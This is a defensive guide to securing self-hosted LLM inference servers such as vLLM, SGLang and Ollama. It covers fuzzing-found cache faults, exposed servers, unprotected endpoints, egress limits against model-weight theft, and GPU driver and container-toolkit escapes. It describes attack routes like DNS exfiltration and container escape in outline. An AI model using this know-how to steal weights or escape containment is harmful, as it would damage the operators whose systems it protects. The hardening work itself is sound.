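A login does not stop an employee, or a thief with an employee's key, from sending valid requests that interfere with other people's. In May 2026 Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, tested for this. Fuzzing means feeding a program large numbers of automatically varied inputs and watching for failures. Fuzzers usually vary one file or request at a time, but these researchers varied whole sequences of requests, because an inference server handles many at once and shares memory between them. Their program, GRIEF, repeats the following steps:

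1. It creates a timed sequence of events, such as sending a request, cancelling it or disconnecting.
2. It changes the timing, adds or removes events, or joins parts of two sequences.
3. It runs the sequence on a live server and looks for crashes, long delays and suspicious answers.
4. It repeats any suspicious sequence under controlled conditions to see whether the problem recurs.

GRIEF needs step 4 because rounding alone can make a healthy server change its answer. It finds the first token that differs between the original answer and the repeat. Suppose the original had "18" and the repeat has "24". If the repeat gives "24" a probability of 41% and "18" 40%, a tiny rounding difference could have caused the change, so GRIEF drops the case. If the repeat instead gives "18" a probability of 0.1%, GRIEF reports a fault.

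The researchers ran GRIEF for eight hours each on vLLM and SGLang, with a small model of half a billion weights. They reported 15 potential vulnerabilities. The developers confirmed 10, and two had received CVE numbers. The breakdown covers 13 of the 15:

| Type of failure | Found | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| One request affects another's data or answer | 7 | 7 |
| One request slows down others | 4 | 2 |
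| The server crashes or stops responding | 2 | 1 |

In the first group, the fault was usually in the KV cache, where the server keeps intermediate results for each conversation. The researchers gave an 8-billion-parameter model mathematics problems alone, alongside a normal request, and alongside a request that triggered one of the faults. With the triggering request, some answers were fluent but wrong, and the server reported no error. The attacker could not control what the wrong answer would be, since three unrelated trigger texts produced exactly the same one. The flaw is therefore better suited to sabotage than to stealing prompts or planting messages.

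In one test, eight clients sent normal requests to vLLM while a ninth repeatedly sent the same unusual but valid request, one at a time. Before the attack, the median wait for the first token was 12.1 milliseconds. During the 47-minute attack, only 16 normal requests received a first token, after a median wait of 18.8 seconds. The server kept running, and the delays ended when the attack did. A gateway that only limits how many requests each caller can have open would not have prevented this.

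GRIEF took about two minutes to find a crash in SGLang's handling of LoRA adapters. Each request in the sequence that triggered it was acceptable by itself, but together they left the scheduler with a wrong record of which adapters were loaded. The server kept answering for a while before it crashed, so the last entries in its log looked normal.

These tests used one fast GPU and small models, so they don't show how often the same faults would occur in a model with 70 billion weights running on two machines. But the faults are in the scheduling and caching code, which larger models also use.

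Caches can also mix up data when identifiers are poorly chosen. Up to version 0.4.6, LMCache shortened each image's identifier to 16 bits when used with vLLM, leaving only 65,536 possible values. With about 300 different images, there is a 50% chance that at least two share an identifier, and the cache may then supply the results for the wrong image. vuln.today lists this as CVE-2026-10813 with a severity of only 1.1 because a deliberate attack requires access to the machine, but mix-ups can also happen by accident.

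### How projects handled disclosure

Researchers normally report a flaw privately and give the maintainers time to fix it before publishing. This worked well for Modular and for Meta, whose developers quickly replaced pickle in Llama Stack. The llama.cpp maintainers released the fix for CVE-2026-137567 two days before VulnCheck disclosed the vulnerability. LMCache's users had to wait up to nine days after publication for a fix.

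Attempts to coordinate disclosure with SGLang's maintainers failed five times between March and July. Orca Security had received no response when it published the March flaws, and CERT/CC received none about the chat-template flaw in April. CERT/CC's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026), from May, and *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026), from 16 July, also report no response. The 30 July note on the six flaws reports unsuccessful attempts too. Users had no patch to install when they learned of most of these flaws, and an intrusion at the company NEAR AI that involved SGLang showed that the risk was real.

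The maintainers were slow to answer, but they merged the fix for the March flaws 16 days after Orca's publication, and CERT/CC later listed version 0.5.10 as fixed. By July they had begun to replace pickle with MessagePack throughout the project. However, `SGLANG_USE_PICKLE_IPC`, the setting that allows pickle between processes, was still on by default at the end of that month, so CERT/CC told users to switch it off.

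Reports can also be closed without anyone deciding to reject them. According to the notes on the August flaw in llama.cpp's RPC server and on another flaw listed in Debian's *CVE-2026-86317*, GitHub closed both reports automatically because of inactivity. Debian still listed its llama.cpp packages as vulnerable to the second flaw.

Part of the cause may be the number of reports. *Keeping up with AI* (Olson, Murphy and Patro, 2026) describes Valkey, an open-source database with a handful of maintainers. The project published five security advisories in its first 21 months and seven in the first eight months of 2026, because AI models have made flaws easy to find. Within two weeks, three researchers independently reported the same bug. SGLang had duplicates too; Antiproof reported one of the March flaws the day before Orca published it. If several people can find a flaw independently within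 weeks, attackers probably can as well, so keeping it secret while a maintainer works through a queue gives less protection than it used to.

### The assumption of a trusted network

Maintainers often reply that strangers should never be able to reach these channels. vLLM's documentation requires operators to limit traffic between machines to a secured network, and llama.cpp's describes the RPC server as "fragile and insecure" and warns against running it on an open network. There is a reasonable case for this position. Encrypting and authenticating the data that the machines exchange for every token they generate takes time and makes the system harder to set up, and it would add little protection on a network that contains only the two GPU machines.

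The argument's weakness is that the software doesn't always stay on the network it is assigned. OSV describes a 2025 vLLM flaw, CVE-2025-47277, in a component that passes data between machines and unpickles what it receives. vLLM gave PyTorch a private address for the channel, but PyTorch used it only for outgoing connections and listened on all interfaces. PyTorch's developers said this was intentional, so vLLM's developers added a workaround that makes the channel listen only on the private address. Three parties had reported the problem independently. This flaw, SGLang's failure to use the specified address and LMCache's Kubernetes example mean that an operator can follow the instructions and still expose a channel that lets anyone who connects run code.

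A company network is also rarely as trustworthy as the assumption requires. If the GPU machines share a network with office laptops, one infected laptop can reach every open channel. The example team should treat access to any internal vLLM port as equivalent to a login on the machine. It can start the server on both machines, have the operating system list every address and port where a program is listening, and compare the list with the settings. It should repeat this after each upgrade, since a new version may open new channels.

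## Restricting network access

An attacker must reach an inference server before exploiting a flaw in it. Many operators leave their servers open to the internet, often without knowing it.

### How many servers are exposed

SentinelLABS and Censys, a company that scans the internet, searched for Ollama servers for 293 days and found 175,108 in 130 countries. Just over 48% advertised tool calling, which lets a model ask other software to act. SentinelLABS considers this the most serious risk, because a stranger's prompt could trigger actions on the owner's systems. The percentage probably overstates the danger, because Ollama lists what a model can do, but a separate program has to carry out the calls, and a scan can't detect whether one is connected.

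Other counts are much lower. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* (2026) compares two searches on Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines. In September 2025 Cisco Talos found 1,139 Ollama servers, and in April 2026 the same query found more than 25,000. Part of the 22-fold rise is probably due to Shodan getting better at recognising Ollama.

A Shodan search counts the servers in its index on one day, while SentinelLABS counted every host that appeared at any time in almost ten months. SentinelLABS saw 36% of these hosts only once, and most of its observations came from a core of about 23,000 persistent hosts, which is close to the April figure. Home internet addresses also change, so a long study may count one machine several times. Therefore, 25,000 is a better estimate than 175,000 of how many servers an attacker could use on a given day.

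The count also depends on what is included. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports a September count by Mysterium VPN of 36,769 exposed "AI endpoints", a broader category than Ollama servers. Only 2% of them required a login.

Anyone who finds an open Ollama server can use its computing time. According to *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, they can also delete models, download others or create one with a system prompt of their choice. The owner might notice a missing model but could easily overlook a changed one. Of 254 European servers sampled, 8% to 12% had a model loaded in memory when queried, so most were idle but still open to changes.

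### One changed address

Ollama normally listens on 127.0.0.1, the numerical form of localhost. A developer who wants to use it from a second computer can change the address to 0.0.0.0, which makes Ollama listen on all network interfaces. Behind a home router, this usually exposes Ollama only to devices on the home network, because the router drops unexpected connections from outside. On a rented cloud server with a public address and no firewall, the same change lets anyone on the internet connect.

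Servers in containers commonly listen on 0.0.0.0. Inside a container, 127.0.0.1 means the container itself, so a server listening only there usually can't be reached from outside. The host's port settings then determine who can connect. By default, Docker opens a published port on all of the host's addresses, so the team should name one private address instead.

Copying an example configuration can override a safe default. SGLang's *Server Arguments* gives 127.0.0.1 as the default host, but the sample configuration on the same page uses 0.0.0.0, which makes the server listen on all network interfaces.

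The example team can't keep everything on 127.0.0.1, because its gateway and two GPU machines have to communicate. It can divide the network into three parts, with a firewall that refuses all other connections:

1. Employees' computers can reach the gateway and nothing behind it.
2. The gateway can reach vLLM's public-facing port on the first GPU machine.
3. The two GPU machines can reach each other over a network of their own.

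### From callers to the gateway

The simplest way to identify callers is an API key, which the client sends with every request. Red Hat's *Configuring API key authentication* describes this as basic protection and recommends also encrypting the connection. Without encryption, anyone who intercepts the traffic can copy the key and use it until somebody revokes it.

If the whole company shares one key, the team can't tell whose copy leaked, and revoking it locks everyone out. The LiteLLM gateway can issue a separate "virtual" key to each developer, so that only the gateway needs direct access to vLLM. For people, the company's login service is better still, as it gives the client a token that expires after an hour or so. Someone who leaves the company then loses access without anyone having to find their keys. Automated programs can't log in like people, but each can have its own key or certificate.

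Knowing who sent a request also helps the gateway keep callers' data apart. vLLM saves intermediate results and reuses them to respond faster when a new prompt begins with the same text. A caller can guess the beginning of a colleague's prompt, send it and measure the delay to check the guess. vLLM's *Security* cites research that used this delay to detect almost perfectly whether the cache held a match of only eight tokens.

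The remedy is a secret called a cache salt. vLLM shares saved results only between requests with the same salt, so the gateway can add a random salt for each user and discard any the client supplies. This makes the cache less effective, because users no longer benefit from each other's requests. According to vLLM's documentation, the salt still doesn't provide full isolation, and customers whose data must stay apart should each have a separate server.

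The gateway should limit the size of requests as well as their number. A request can set how many alternative answers the model writes, and vLLM allows up to 16,384 by default. The vLLM project suggests a limit of 64 or 128 for public services. Limits on the number of requests can also admit more than the configured value. Each copy of SGLang's gateway counts requests separately, so three copies, each limited to 256 simultaneous requests, admit up to 768 in total.

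### From the gateway to the server

vLLM can require an API key of its own, but the key covers only web addresses that begin with certain prefixes. In an older release, the only one was `/v1`. The current list adds `/v2`, `/inference` and `/cohere`, and many functions are still outside it:

| Function | Example address | Does the key protect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | `/v1/chat/completions` | Yes |
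| Loading a LoRA adapter, if enabled | `/v1/load_lora_adapter` | Yes |
| Running the model through an interface made for Amazon's SageMaker | `/invocations` | No |
| Pausing the server | `/pause` | No |
| Cancelling other callers' requests | `/abort_requests` | No |
| Replacing the model's weights | `/update_weights` | No |
| Running internal functions, in development mode only | `/collective_rpc` | No |

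Even after a team sets a key, a stranger without it could still get answers from the model through `/invocations` or stop the service with a single request. The team may miss this if it tests only the chat function, which returns an error without the key. vLLM therefore advises operators not to rely on the key alone and recommends a reverse proxy, a program that receives requests on the server's behalf and forwards only those sent to permitted addresses. OpenVINO's *Security Considerations* gives the same advice for another model server.

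A chat service needs few endpoints, so the example team's gateway could forward only `/v1/chat/completions` and `/v1/models` and refuse everything else, including any endpoints that a later version of vLLM might add. The firewall has to block every other route to vLLM's port, or a caller could bypass the gateway.

According to SGLang's current documentation, the server rejects all requests for administrative functions, such as replacing the weights, unless the operator has set a separate administrator key and the caller supplies it. The ordinary key doesn't unlock these functions. Older versions were less strict. Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists releases up to and including 0.5.15 as affected by the flaw that let strangers copy the weights from servers with no keys set (*CVE-2026-15978*, 2026). A team should set both keys and still keep the server behind a gateway.

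The defaults also differ between related projects. To stay compatible with earlier versions, SGLang-Omni's *RL Admin Control* leaves administrative functions open unless the operator sets a key. Someone who knows SGLang's rules could easily assume they apply to SGLang-Omni too.

### Mutual certificates

A gateway can prove its identity to the server with a certificate instead of a key. On an ordinary encrypted connection only the server presents one. With mutual TLS, both sides do:

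1. The server sends its certificate, and the gateway checks that a trusted authority issued it for that server.
2. The server asks for the gateway's certificate and checks who issued it.
3. The gateway signs data from this particular connection with its private key, which proves that the certificate is its own.
4. The gateway can now send a request.

With mutual TLS, the client's private key never crosses the network, so an eavesdropper can't steal it as they could an unencrypted API key. The server rejects clients without a certificate before they can send a request, so they can't reach bugs in the code that processes requests. API7's *Client mTLS Authentication* recommends mutual TLS for traffic between machines and where a key or token isn't enough.

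The main drawback is the work of issuing certificates and renewing them before they expire, which is substantial for a thousand laptops but small for one gateway and one server. If the same company authority also issues certificates to every laptop, and vLLM's proxy checks only the issuer, every laptop can connect. The team can prevent this by using a small authority only for the serving stack.

SGLang's gateway supports mutual certificates for its connections to inference servers, but by default it doesn't require callers to log in and uses unencrypted connections. It serves monitoring data on a separate port, which listens on all interfaces by default. A gateway's listening addresses therefore need to be checked as well as those of the server behind it.

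### Between the GPU machines

The two GPU machines exchange intermediate results through PyTorch, which neither checks who is connecting nor encrypts the data, so the vLLM project tells operators to put this traffic on an isolated network.

Two machines can be connected by a cable between two spare network ports, with no other device attached. Each machine also has a network port that faces the gateway, and PyTorch may listen there too. The team should therefore set `VLLM_HOST_IP` on each machine to its address on the private cable and have the firewall block vLLM's internal ports on all other network connections. A single machine also needs the firewall rule, since vLLM can use the same PyTorch component there.

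vLLM can't encrypt these channels, so a company whose rules require encryption has to add it outside vLLM, for instance with IPsec, which encrypts all traffic between two machines.

Some teams use Ray, a system for distributing Python programs, to start vLLM across several machines. Anyone who can submit work to a Ray cluster can run code on all of its machines. In one mode, vLLM also copies nearly all of the first machine's environment variables to the others, including any passwords and hub tokens stored there. Operators can exclude variables by name, and a server with its model already on disk doesn't need a hub token.

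vLLM's optional gRPC interface, another way for programs to send it requests, has neither a login nor encryption. It is off by default, and the example team has no reason to turn it on.

### Outgoing traffic

Once the model, packages and container image are on disk, an inference server rarely needs the internet. The team can set the firewall to block all new connections from the GPU machines except those to a few internal destinations, such as the log server. Employees still receive answers because the answers travel back over connections that the gateway opened.

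Restricting network access limits what malicious code can do after it gets in. The LiteLLM malware of March 2026 sent stolen credentials to an outside web address, and the upload would have failed from a machine with no route to the internet. This restriction would also have blocked the attack that makes LMDeploy connect to the attacker's machine, if that machine was outside the company.

Three things commonly stop working:

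- **Downloads at startup.** The server can't fetch a missing model or package, so the team has to supply everything in advance.
- **Images sent as links.** The server can't open the link.
- **Tools that use the web.** A search tool needs access to outside sites. vLLM's demonstration tools, which are off by default, include one that runs Python written by the model. Its container can reach whatever network the host allows, so it needs its own outgoing rules.

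If clients can't include images in the request itself, the team can use vLLM's `--allowed-media-domains` setting to restrict links to named sites, such as the company's own image store. The team should also configure vLLM not to follow redirects. By default, vLLM stops any download at 256 MB.

vLLM enforces this list itself, so an intruder's code in the same container can ignore it. A second list has to be outside the container. Ordinary firewalls filter by numerical address, which works badly for large websites because they share addresses and change them often. An outgoing proxy can filter by name instead, and the firewall then lets the server contact only the proxy.

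The sites on the proxy's list need more care. vLLM's example of permitted image sources includes github.com, which is reasonable if vLLM only reads pictures from it. On the proxy's list, the same entry could let an intruder upload stolen files, because anyone can open a GitHub account. An attacker can also send out data through DNS lookups, by hiding small pieces of it in the names a machine looks up, so the GPU machines should be able to look up only internal names.

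### The arithmetic of weight theft

If an intruder finds a way to send data out, a limit on outgoing bandwidth can delay the theft of a large model. At one gigabit per second, copying the 140 GB of weights in the example takes about 19 minutes.

| Outgoing limit | 140 GB, 16 bits per weight | 35 GB, four bits per weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 19 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 10 Mbit/s | 31 hours | 8 hours |
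| 1 Mbit/s | 13 days | 3 days |

The team should plan with the right-hand column even if it serves the 16-bit version. An intruder who can run code on the GPU machines can quantise the model there and steal the smaller copy.

Whether a bandwidth limit is practical depends on normal traffic. Suppose 60 people receive answers at the same time, each at 20 tokens per second. Streaming wraps every token in a message of perhaps 250 bytes, so the server sends 300,000 bytes per second, or 2.4 Mbit/s. A limit of 1 Mbit/s would make the chat lag badly, while 10 Mbit/s is about four times what the server needs. A service that returns images or audio would need much more.

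The limit must not apply to the cable between the GPU machines. For each token of a prompt, a model with the dimensions of Llama 3 70B passes at least 8,192 two-byte numbers from one machine to the other. An 8,000-token prompt therefore requires sending about 131 MB, which takes about a second at 1 Gbit/s and 105 seconds at 10 Mbit/s. The limit belongs at the exits from the GPU network, including the connection to the gateway, because an intruder could disguise pieces of the model as answers. It should apply to the two machines' combined traffic, because with separate limits an intruder who controls both could send half the model from each and finish in half the time.

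Anthropic introduced outbound bandwidth limits to protect its own model weights in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Such limits work best for large models. At 10 Mbit/s, a one-terabyte model would take more than nine days to copy, but a 400 MB LoRA adapter would take about five minutes. If the team has put its private training into such an adapter, the limit hardly protects it. Keys and prompts are smaller still. Even for the full model, the delay helps only if somebody notices the transfer before it finishes.

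### The gateway as a target

A gateway is a valuable target because it handles every prompt, can hold keys to several commercial services, and controls what each user may do. The LiteLLM gateway was hit by malicious releases twice in 2026, and its genuine code also had serious flaws.

*Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool* (Palmer, 2026) reports on two vulnerabilities in the LiteLLM gateway that the security company Check Point published in October. In CVE-2026-35029, LiteLLM failed to check a user's permissions, so anyone with an account, not just administrators, could change the gateway's settings and have it run Python code from cloud storage. CVE-2026-59823 let a user redirect the gateway's outgoing requests and obtain the keys it sends to AI providers.

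Version 1.83.9 fixed both. A team that had stayed on 1.82.6 since March to avoid that month's malware was still vulnerable to them.

If the gateway forwards requests to commercial models, it needs internet access, but only to those providers. An allowlist limiting outbound connections to their exact hostnames would probably have stopped the stolen keys from reaching an attacker's server. It might also have stopped the gateway from fetching the attacker's Python code, unless the team had allowed, for another purpose, the cloud storage service that hosted the code.

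Removing the gateway would be worse, because callers could then reach all the functions that vLLM's key doesn't protect. But the program in front of vLLM doesn't have to hold anyone else's keys. If the example team serves only its own model, a plain reverse proxy such as nginx or Envoy is enough. It can check certificates, filter addresses and limit requests, and it has far less code for managing users and providers than the gateway.

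If employees also use commercial models, the team can run LiteLLM on a separate machine only for those requests. A break-in on that machine would expose the providers' API keys but not the prompts sent to the in-house model. The team would have a second set of accounts and logs to maintain. Spending limits at each provider would reduce the charges from a stolen key.

Palmer also passes on Check Point's advice to remove unused accounts and test whether user restrictions are enforced. The team can test the restrictions by logging in as an ordinary employee and trying each administrative function. It should repeat the test after every upgrade, since the settings page may show the right permissions even when the program doesn't enforce them.

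## Containing the server process and its GPUs

An attacker who runs code inside vLLM, through a crafted request or a poisoned package, has access to everything the process has, including the prompts in its memory, the weights and the answers it sends back. Restricting the container can keep the attacker away from the host, the company's credentials and the files the server will use the next time it starts, but it does not protect the prompts, weights or answers.

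### Removing what the server does not need

Many container images start their program as root. On an ordinary Docker installation, root inside the container has the same account number as root on the host, so an attacker who escapes may control the whole machine. vLLM does not need root to use a GPU, so the team should run it as an unprivileged user and also turn on user namespaces, which translate account numbers between container and host. *Deep-dive into the deployment of an on-premise low-privileged LLM server* (Senges, 2026) describes this arrangement at the security company Synacktiv. The server runs as user 1000 inside its container and as user 101000 on the host, so an escaped process would have almost no rights.

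Linux divides root's powers into about forty capabilities, such as changing network settings or loading kernel modules. Docker grants a container fourteen by default. vLLM can normally run with none, but may need the capability to lock memory in place if it uses a fast network card that writes directly into a program's memory. The `no-new-privileges` setting prevents a process from gaining rights by starting a program that runs as root.

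A system call is a program's request to the kernel, for instance to open a file. A system-call filter blocks calls a program should never make, which keeps attackers from reaching many kernel flaws. Such flaws stay useful to attackers for years. iThome's *容器逃逸* (in Chinese) reports that in June 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned of attacks using CVE-2022-0492, a four-year-old Linux flaw that iThome classes as a container escape. Docker's default filter suits most inference servers, but it has to permit `ioctl`, the call programs use to control devices such as GPUs.

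A read-only file system stops an attacker from editing vLLM's code, the chat template or the weights on disk, so a restart removes any changes made in memory. vLLM still needs somewhere to put temporary files and the GPU code it compiles at startup, and the team can provide a small in-memory folder that disappears with the container. The folder has to allow code to run from it, because vLLM loads some of the compiled code as libraries, so an attacker can also run code from it.

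The worker processes for a machine's two GPUs exchange data through shared memory, and Docker's default of 64 MB is often too little. A reply in the forum thread *Benchmarking vllm performance* repeats vLLM's advice to either use the host's shared memory with `--ipc=host` or enlarge the container's own with `--shm-size`. Enlarging the container's shared memory is safer because the host's may contain other programs' data.

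Guides to running vLLM on several machines often use host networking, which saves some configuration. The container can then use every network the host is connected to and reach services that listen only on the host's localhost. Synacktiv instead gave its container no network. Its inference server, llama.cpp, answers through a Unix socket, a file that programs on the same machine can use as a connection. The example team can't do this while its model spans two machines, but it can limit the container to two networks, one for the gateway and one for the cable between the machines.

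The container must also have no access to Docker's control socket. Docker runs as root, so any process that can use this socket can start a new container with the host's entire disk attached. An inference server doesn't need the socket, though monitoring tools sometimes do. On Kubernetes, permission to create containers can be just as dangerous, and the LiteLLM malware of March 2026 tried to exploit that permission.

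Once the model is on disk, vLLM needs no hub token, cloud key or database password. Kubernetes puts an access token in each container by default, and the team should switch that off. If the server needs a credential, for instance to send logs, it should expire within an hour or so and permit only that task. An attacker who copies it and then loses access to the container can't use it for long.

Each service should have its own identity, not just the program that downloads the model. If the logging service has a separate account, for example, an attacker inside vLLM can add log entries but can't delete the existing ones.

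### Why a GPU weakens containment

A web server needs only a fairly small set of kernel functions. vLLM also needs the GPU driver, a very large program that runs partly in the host's kernel. Each `ioctl` call to the driver contains a command number, and the driver accepts many commands, each with its own data format. A filter that permits `ioctl` without checking the command number lets all of them through, and a flaw in how the driver handles any one could give a process in the container control of the kernel.

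The security company Quarkslab demonstrated this with two flaws in NVIDIA's open-source Linux driver. An unprivileged process could exploit a missing check to crash a kernel task partway through a driver function. The crash left the driver with a pointer to memory that the kernel then freed, and Quarkslab used that pointer to read and write kernel memory. The demonstration ran on a laptop and relied partly on the webcam's driver, so it would not work unchanged on a GPU server. NVIDIA fixed both flaws in October 2025. Quarkslab notes that only one driver function uses the safer code and that others might still be vulnerable after a crash, though it had not tested this.

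New driver flaws appear several times a year. OSG (2026), a consortium for shared scientific computing, told its members in May to update their Linux GPU drivers, starting with shared machines and those that run outsiders' programs. ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud’s Hypervisor* (2026) lists five more high-severity flaws, published on 30 September. OSG warns that an update may require a reboot. In the example deployment, rebooting either machine stops the whole service, because each holds half the model. The team needs a regular maintenance hour, or it will tend to put updates off.

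An attack on NHN Cloud, disclosed on 6 December 2026, may have followed this route. The company runs South Korea's National AI Data Center in Gwangju. KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach* reports that an attacker used an NVIDIA driver flaw to get into a container. Malware was later found on some hypervisors, the programs that run customers' virtual machines, and some of those machines communicated with an outside system. A report by the broadcaster CCTV, in Sina's *英伟达GPU，被曝存在安全漏洞* (2026) (in Chinese), dates the first attempt to about 5:25 a.m. on 29 November.

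NHN Cloud has not named the flaw or explained how the attacker got from the container to the hypervisors. According to ThreatRoundup, the company disabled the API of a compromised management tool, so the attacker may have used administrative access for that step rather than a second software flaw. The incident is a good reason to update drivers, but it doesn't yet prove that a driver flaw alone broke the isolation between containers and virtual machines.

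### The NVIDIA Container Toolkit escape

To use a GPU, a container needs the driver's device files and libraries. On most NVIDIA systems, the NVIDIA Container Toolkit adds them using hooks, small programs that run on the host while the container is being set up. In an ordinary installation, these hooks run as root, yet they process settings from an image that an untrusted party may have built.

Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes CVE-2025-23266, a flaw in one of the hooks. The hook inherited environment variables from the container image, so an attacker could use a malicious image to make it run code from that image, with full control of the host, before the container's own program started. Wiz's researchers entered the attack in the Pwn2Own Berlin hacking contest in May 2025, and NVIDIA published a fix on 15 July. The flaw has a severity score of 9.0 out of 10.

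CERT-Renater's *Note d'Information No. 2025/VULN454* (2025) reproduces NVIDIA's bulletin. It lists the first fixed versions as 1.17.8 for the toolkit and 25.3.1 for the GPU Operator, which installs the toolkit on Kubernetes clusters. Wiz lists 25.3.1 as still affected, but NVIDIA's own list is the better guide. Administrators who could not update immediately could disable the hook.

Cloud services that run customers' own images on shared GPU machines were most at risk, since one customer could have taken over a host and read the data and models of every other customer on it. An intruder inside the example team's running vLLM container could not have used the flaw directly, because the hook runs only while a container is being created. They would first have had to get a container started from an altered image, which a check of the image's digest would have blocked. Wiz notes that hosts were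 at risk even if they could not be reached from the internet.

Running the container software without root, as Synacktiv does with Podman, also reduces the damage from such a flaw, because a hook then has only the rights of the account that started the container.

The toolkit has had other serious flaws. Wiz had found a similar escape, CVE-2024-0132, in 2024, and iThome reports that NVIDIA's first fix for it was incomplete. At Pwn2Own Berlin in May 2026, a researcher from IBM exploited the toolkit with a single bug and won $50,000, according to the organiser, Zero Day Initiative (2026).

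INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026), published on 1 July, describes a race condition in the toolkit, which checks something and then uses it a moment later. An attacker who changes it in between may be able to run code and gain further privileges. The flaw has a severity score of 8.5. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* lists versions up to 1.19.0 as affected and 1.19.1 as fixed. This could be the contest bug, but neither record links the two.

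### gVisor, Kata Containers and virtual machines

Wiz concludes that containers are not a strong security barrier and recommends adding at least one stronger layer, such as virtualisation. The main options differ in how much of the host's kernel an attacker can reach.

gVisor is a user-space kernel, an ordinary program that handles a container's system calls itself and makes only a limited set of calls to the real kernel. gVisor's *GPU Support* explains that GPU commands are an exception. gVisor copies them and forwards them to the host's NVIDIA driver, because reproducing the driver would be impractical. It forwards only commands on a fixed list, which its developers drew up by running many GPU programs, and blocks the rest. It therefore protects against many ordinary Linux flaws and against driver flaws in the blocked commands, but not against flaws in the commands it forwards. It also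 can't contain a flaw in a toolkit hook, which runs on the host outside the sandbox.

The list has to match the driver exactly, because NVIDIA can change the data formats between releases. gVisor supports only certain driver versions, so the team has to check that it supports a new driver before installing an urgent fix. A setting can force gVisor to accept another version, but its developers don't support that.

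gVisor's documentation describes the overhead for GPU programs as negligible but gives no figures. *Caging the Agents* (2026) measured an extra 2 to 5 milliseconds for opening a network connection and 20% to 40% for reading files in sequence. Those tests used agents that called a model on another company's servers, so they don't show how gVisor affects a local GPU.

For the example team, slower file reading would mainly affect startup. If each machine reads its 70 GB of weights at 2 GB per second, loading takes 35 seconds, and gVisor would raise that to between 42 and 49. A 300-token answer at 20 tokens per second takes 15 seconds, so an extra 5 milliseconds at the start is trivial. Traffic between the two GPU machines is a bigger concern, because every token requires a transfer. If gVisor added one millisecond to each transfer, a 300-token answer would take 0.3 seconds longer. The team should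 measure the added delay between machines before adopting gVisor.

Kata Containers runs each container in a small virtual machine with its own kernel. *Securing Operating Systems Through Fine-grained Kernel Access Limitation for IoT Systems* (2025) rates Kata's isolation as stronger than gVisor's, because gVisor leaves some system calls to the host, but notes that Kata performs worse than an ordinary Docker container. For full GPU performance, the host passes the whole device through to the virtual machine, which runs its own copy of the driver. An attacker who exploits a driver flaw gets control of the virtual machine's kernel but still has to break through the hypervisor to reach the host.

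Virtual machines can also share one GPU through NVIDIA's Virtual GPU Manager, which runs on the host. This exposes more of the host's NVIDIA code to attack. eSecurity Planet's *Nvidia GPU Driver Flaws Enable Privilege Escalation Across Platforms* describes a flaw in the manager, CVE-2025-33220, that could let a malicious virtual machine compromise the hypervisor. Passing a whole GPU through to one virtual machine avoids this particular risk.

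A virtual machine still depends on the host's kernel. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports on CVE-2026-99999, a flaw in Linux's networking code. Paulos Yibelo, a researcher at the security firm pwn.ai, demonstrated it against the hosting company Vercel, using GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the reasoning. Code in one of Vercel's virtual machines could read about 32 bytes of the host's memory with each network packet it sent, so reading one megabyte would have taken about 31,000 packets.

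On test machines set up like Vercel's, Yibelo also crashed the host and took control of it. Vercel said nobody had read customers' data, and nobody had reported a real attack. The flaw was in the host's kernel, not the virtual-machine software, so a team that uses virtual machines has to keep both up to date.

| Arrangement | What an attacker gains from a GPU driver flaw | GPU support | Slowdown |
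|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | The host | Full | Usually small |
| gVisor | The host, if gVisor forwards the vulnerable command | Selected GPUs and driver versions | 20–40% for reading files; no figure for text generation |
| Kata or another virtual machine with its own GPU | The virtual machine | Whole GPUs | Some, compared with Docker; no figure for text generation |
| Separate physical machine | That machine | Full | None, but spare capacity may sit idle |

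Senges considered virtual machines and expected better isolation, but also lower performance, harder administration and tedious upgrades. Synacktiv chose containers because its server had no internet access and anyone can inspect the driver's open-source code. That is a sensible compromise for a company whose only users are its own employees, but a cloud service that runs strangers' code needs stronger isolation.

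### Several users on one GPU

With time-slicing, several processes take turns on one GPU. The driver gives each its own memory addresses, so one normally can't read another's data. But one process can use up most of the memory or slow down the other processes, and some errors stop every process on the GPU.

Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), an NVIDIA feature, divides the hardware instead, giving each partition its own memory and computing units. Only high-end data-centre GPUs offer it, according to *GPU-Virt-Bench* (VG and PS, 2025). *GPU-Virt-Bench* provides 56 measurements for comparing MIG with software alternatives such as HAMi-core, which limits each program's memory and computing time. HAMi-core works through a library inside the program it limits, so an attacker who controls the program may be able to get around it.

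MIG doesn't protect against driver flaws when all the partitions belong to the same host, because they share one driver. It's also hard to combine with gVisor, which doesn't give containers the device files that MIG uses. The example model needs all four GPUs, so the team has nothing to partition. MIG would suit a company with several small models on one large card.

When one process ends and another gets the same GPU memory, the second can read old prompts unless the driver has cleared them. Before a GPU moves from one department to another, the team should stop the old server completely and reboot the machine. Inside a running vLLM server, conversations constantly reuse one another's memory, and only the scheduler's records keep them separate. The fuzzing tests of May 2026 found errors in this kind of record-keeping that changed other users' answers.

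Users who share a vLLM server can also test guesses about one another's prompts by timing its responses, because the server processes cached prompts faster. On Synacktiv's GPU, a model with 120 billion weights processed a 2,048-token prompt in 0.24 seconds, at about 8,700 tokens per second. A caller can easily notice if caching removes most of that delay.

Giving each user a separate cache salt prevents this but uses more memory. Suppose 60 employees all use the same 1,000-token system prompt. With a shared cache, vLLM stores the prompt's intermediate results once, in about 0.33 GB. With separate salts it may store them 60 times, in about 20 GB, or 11% of the 180 GB that the four GPUs have free for conversations. The team can spare that much memory. If the employees belong to two departments that trust their own members but not each other, using one salt per department takes only a thirtieth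 as much.

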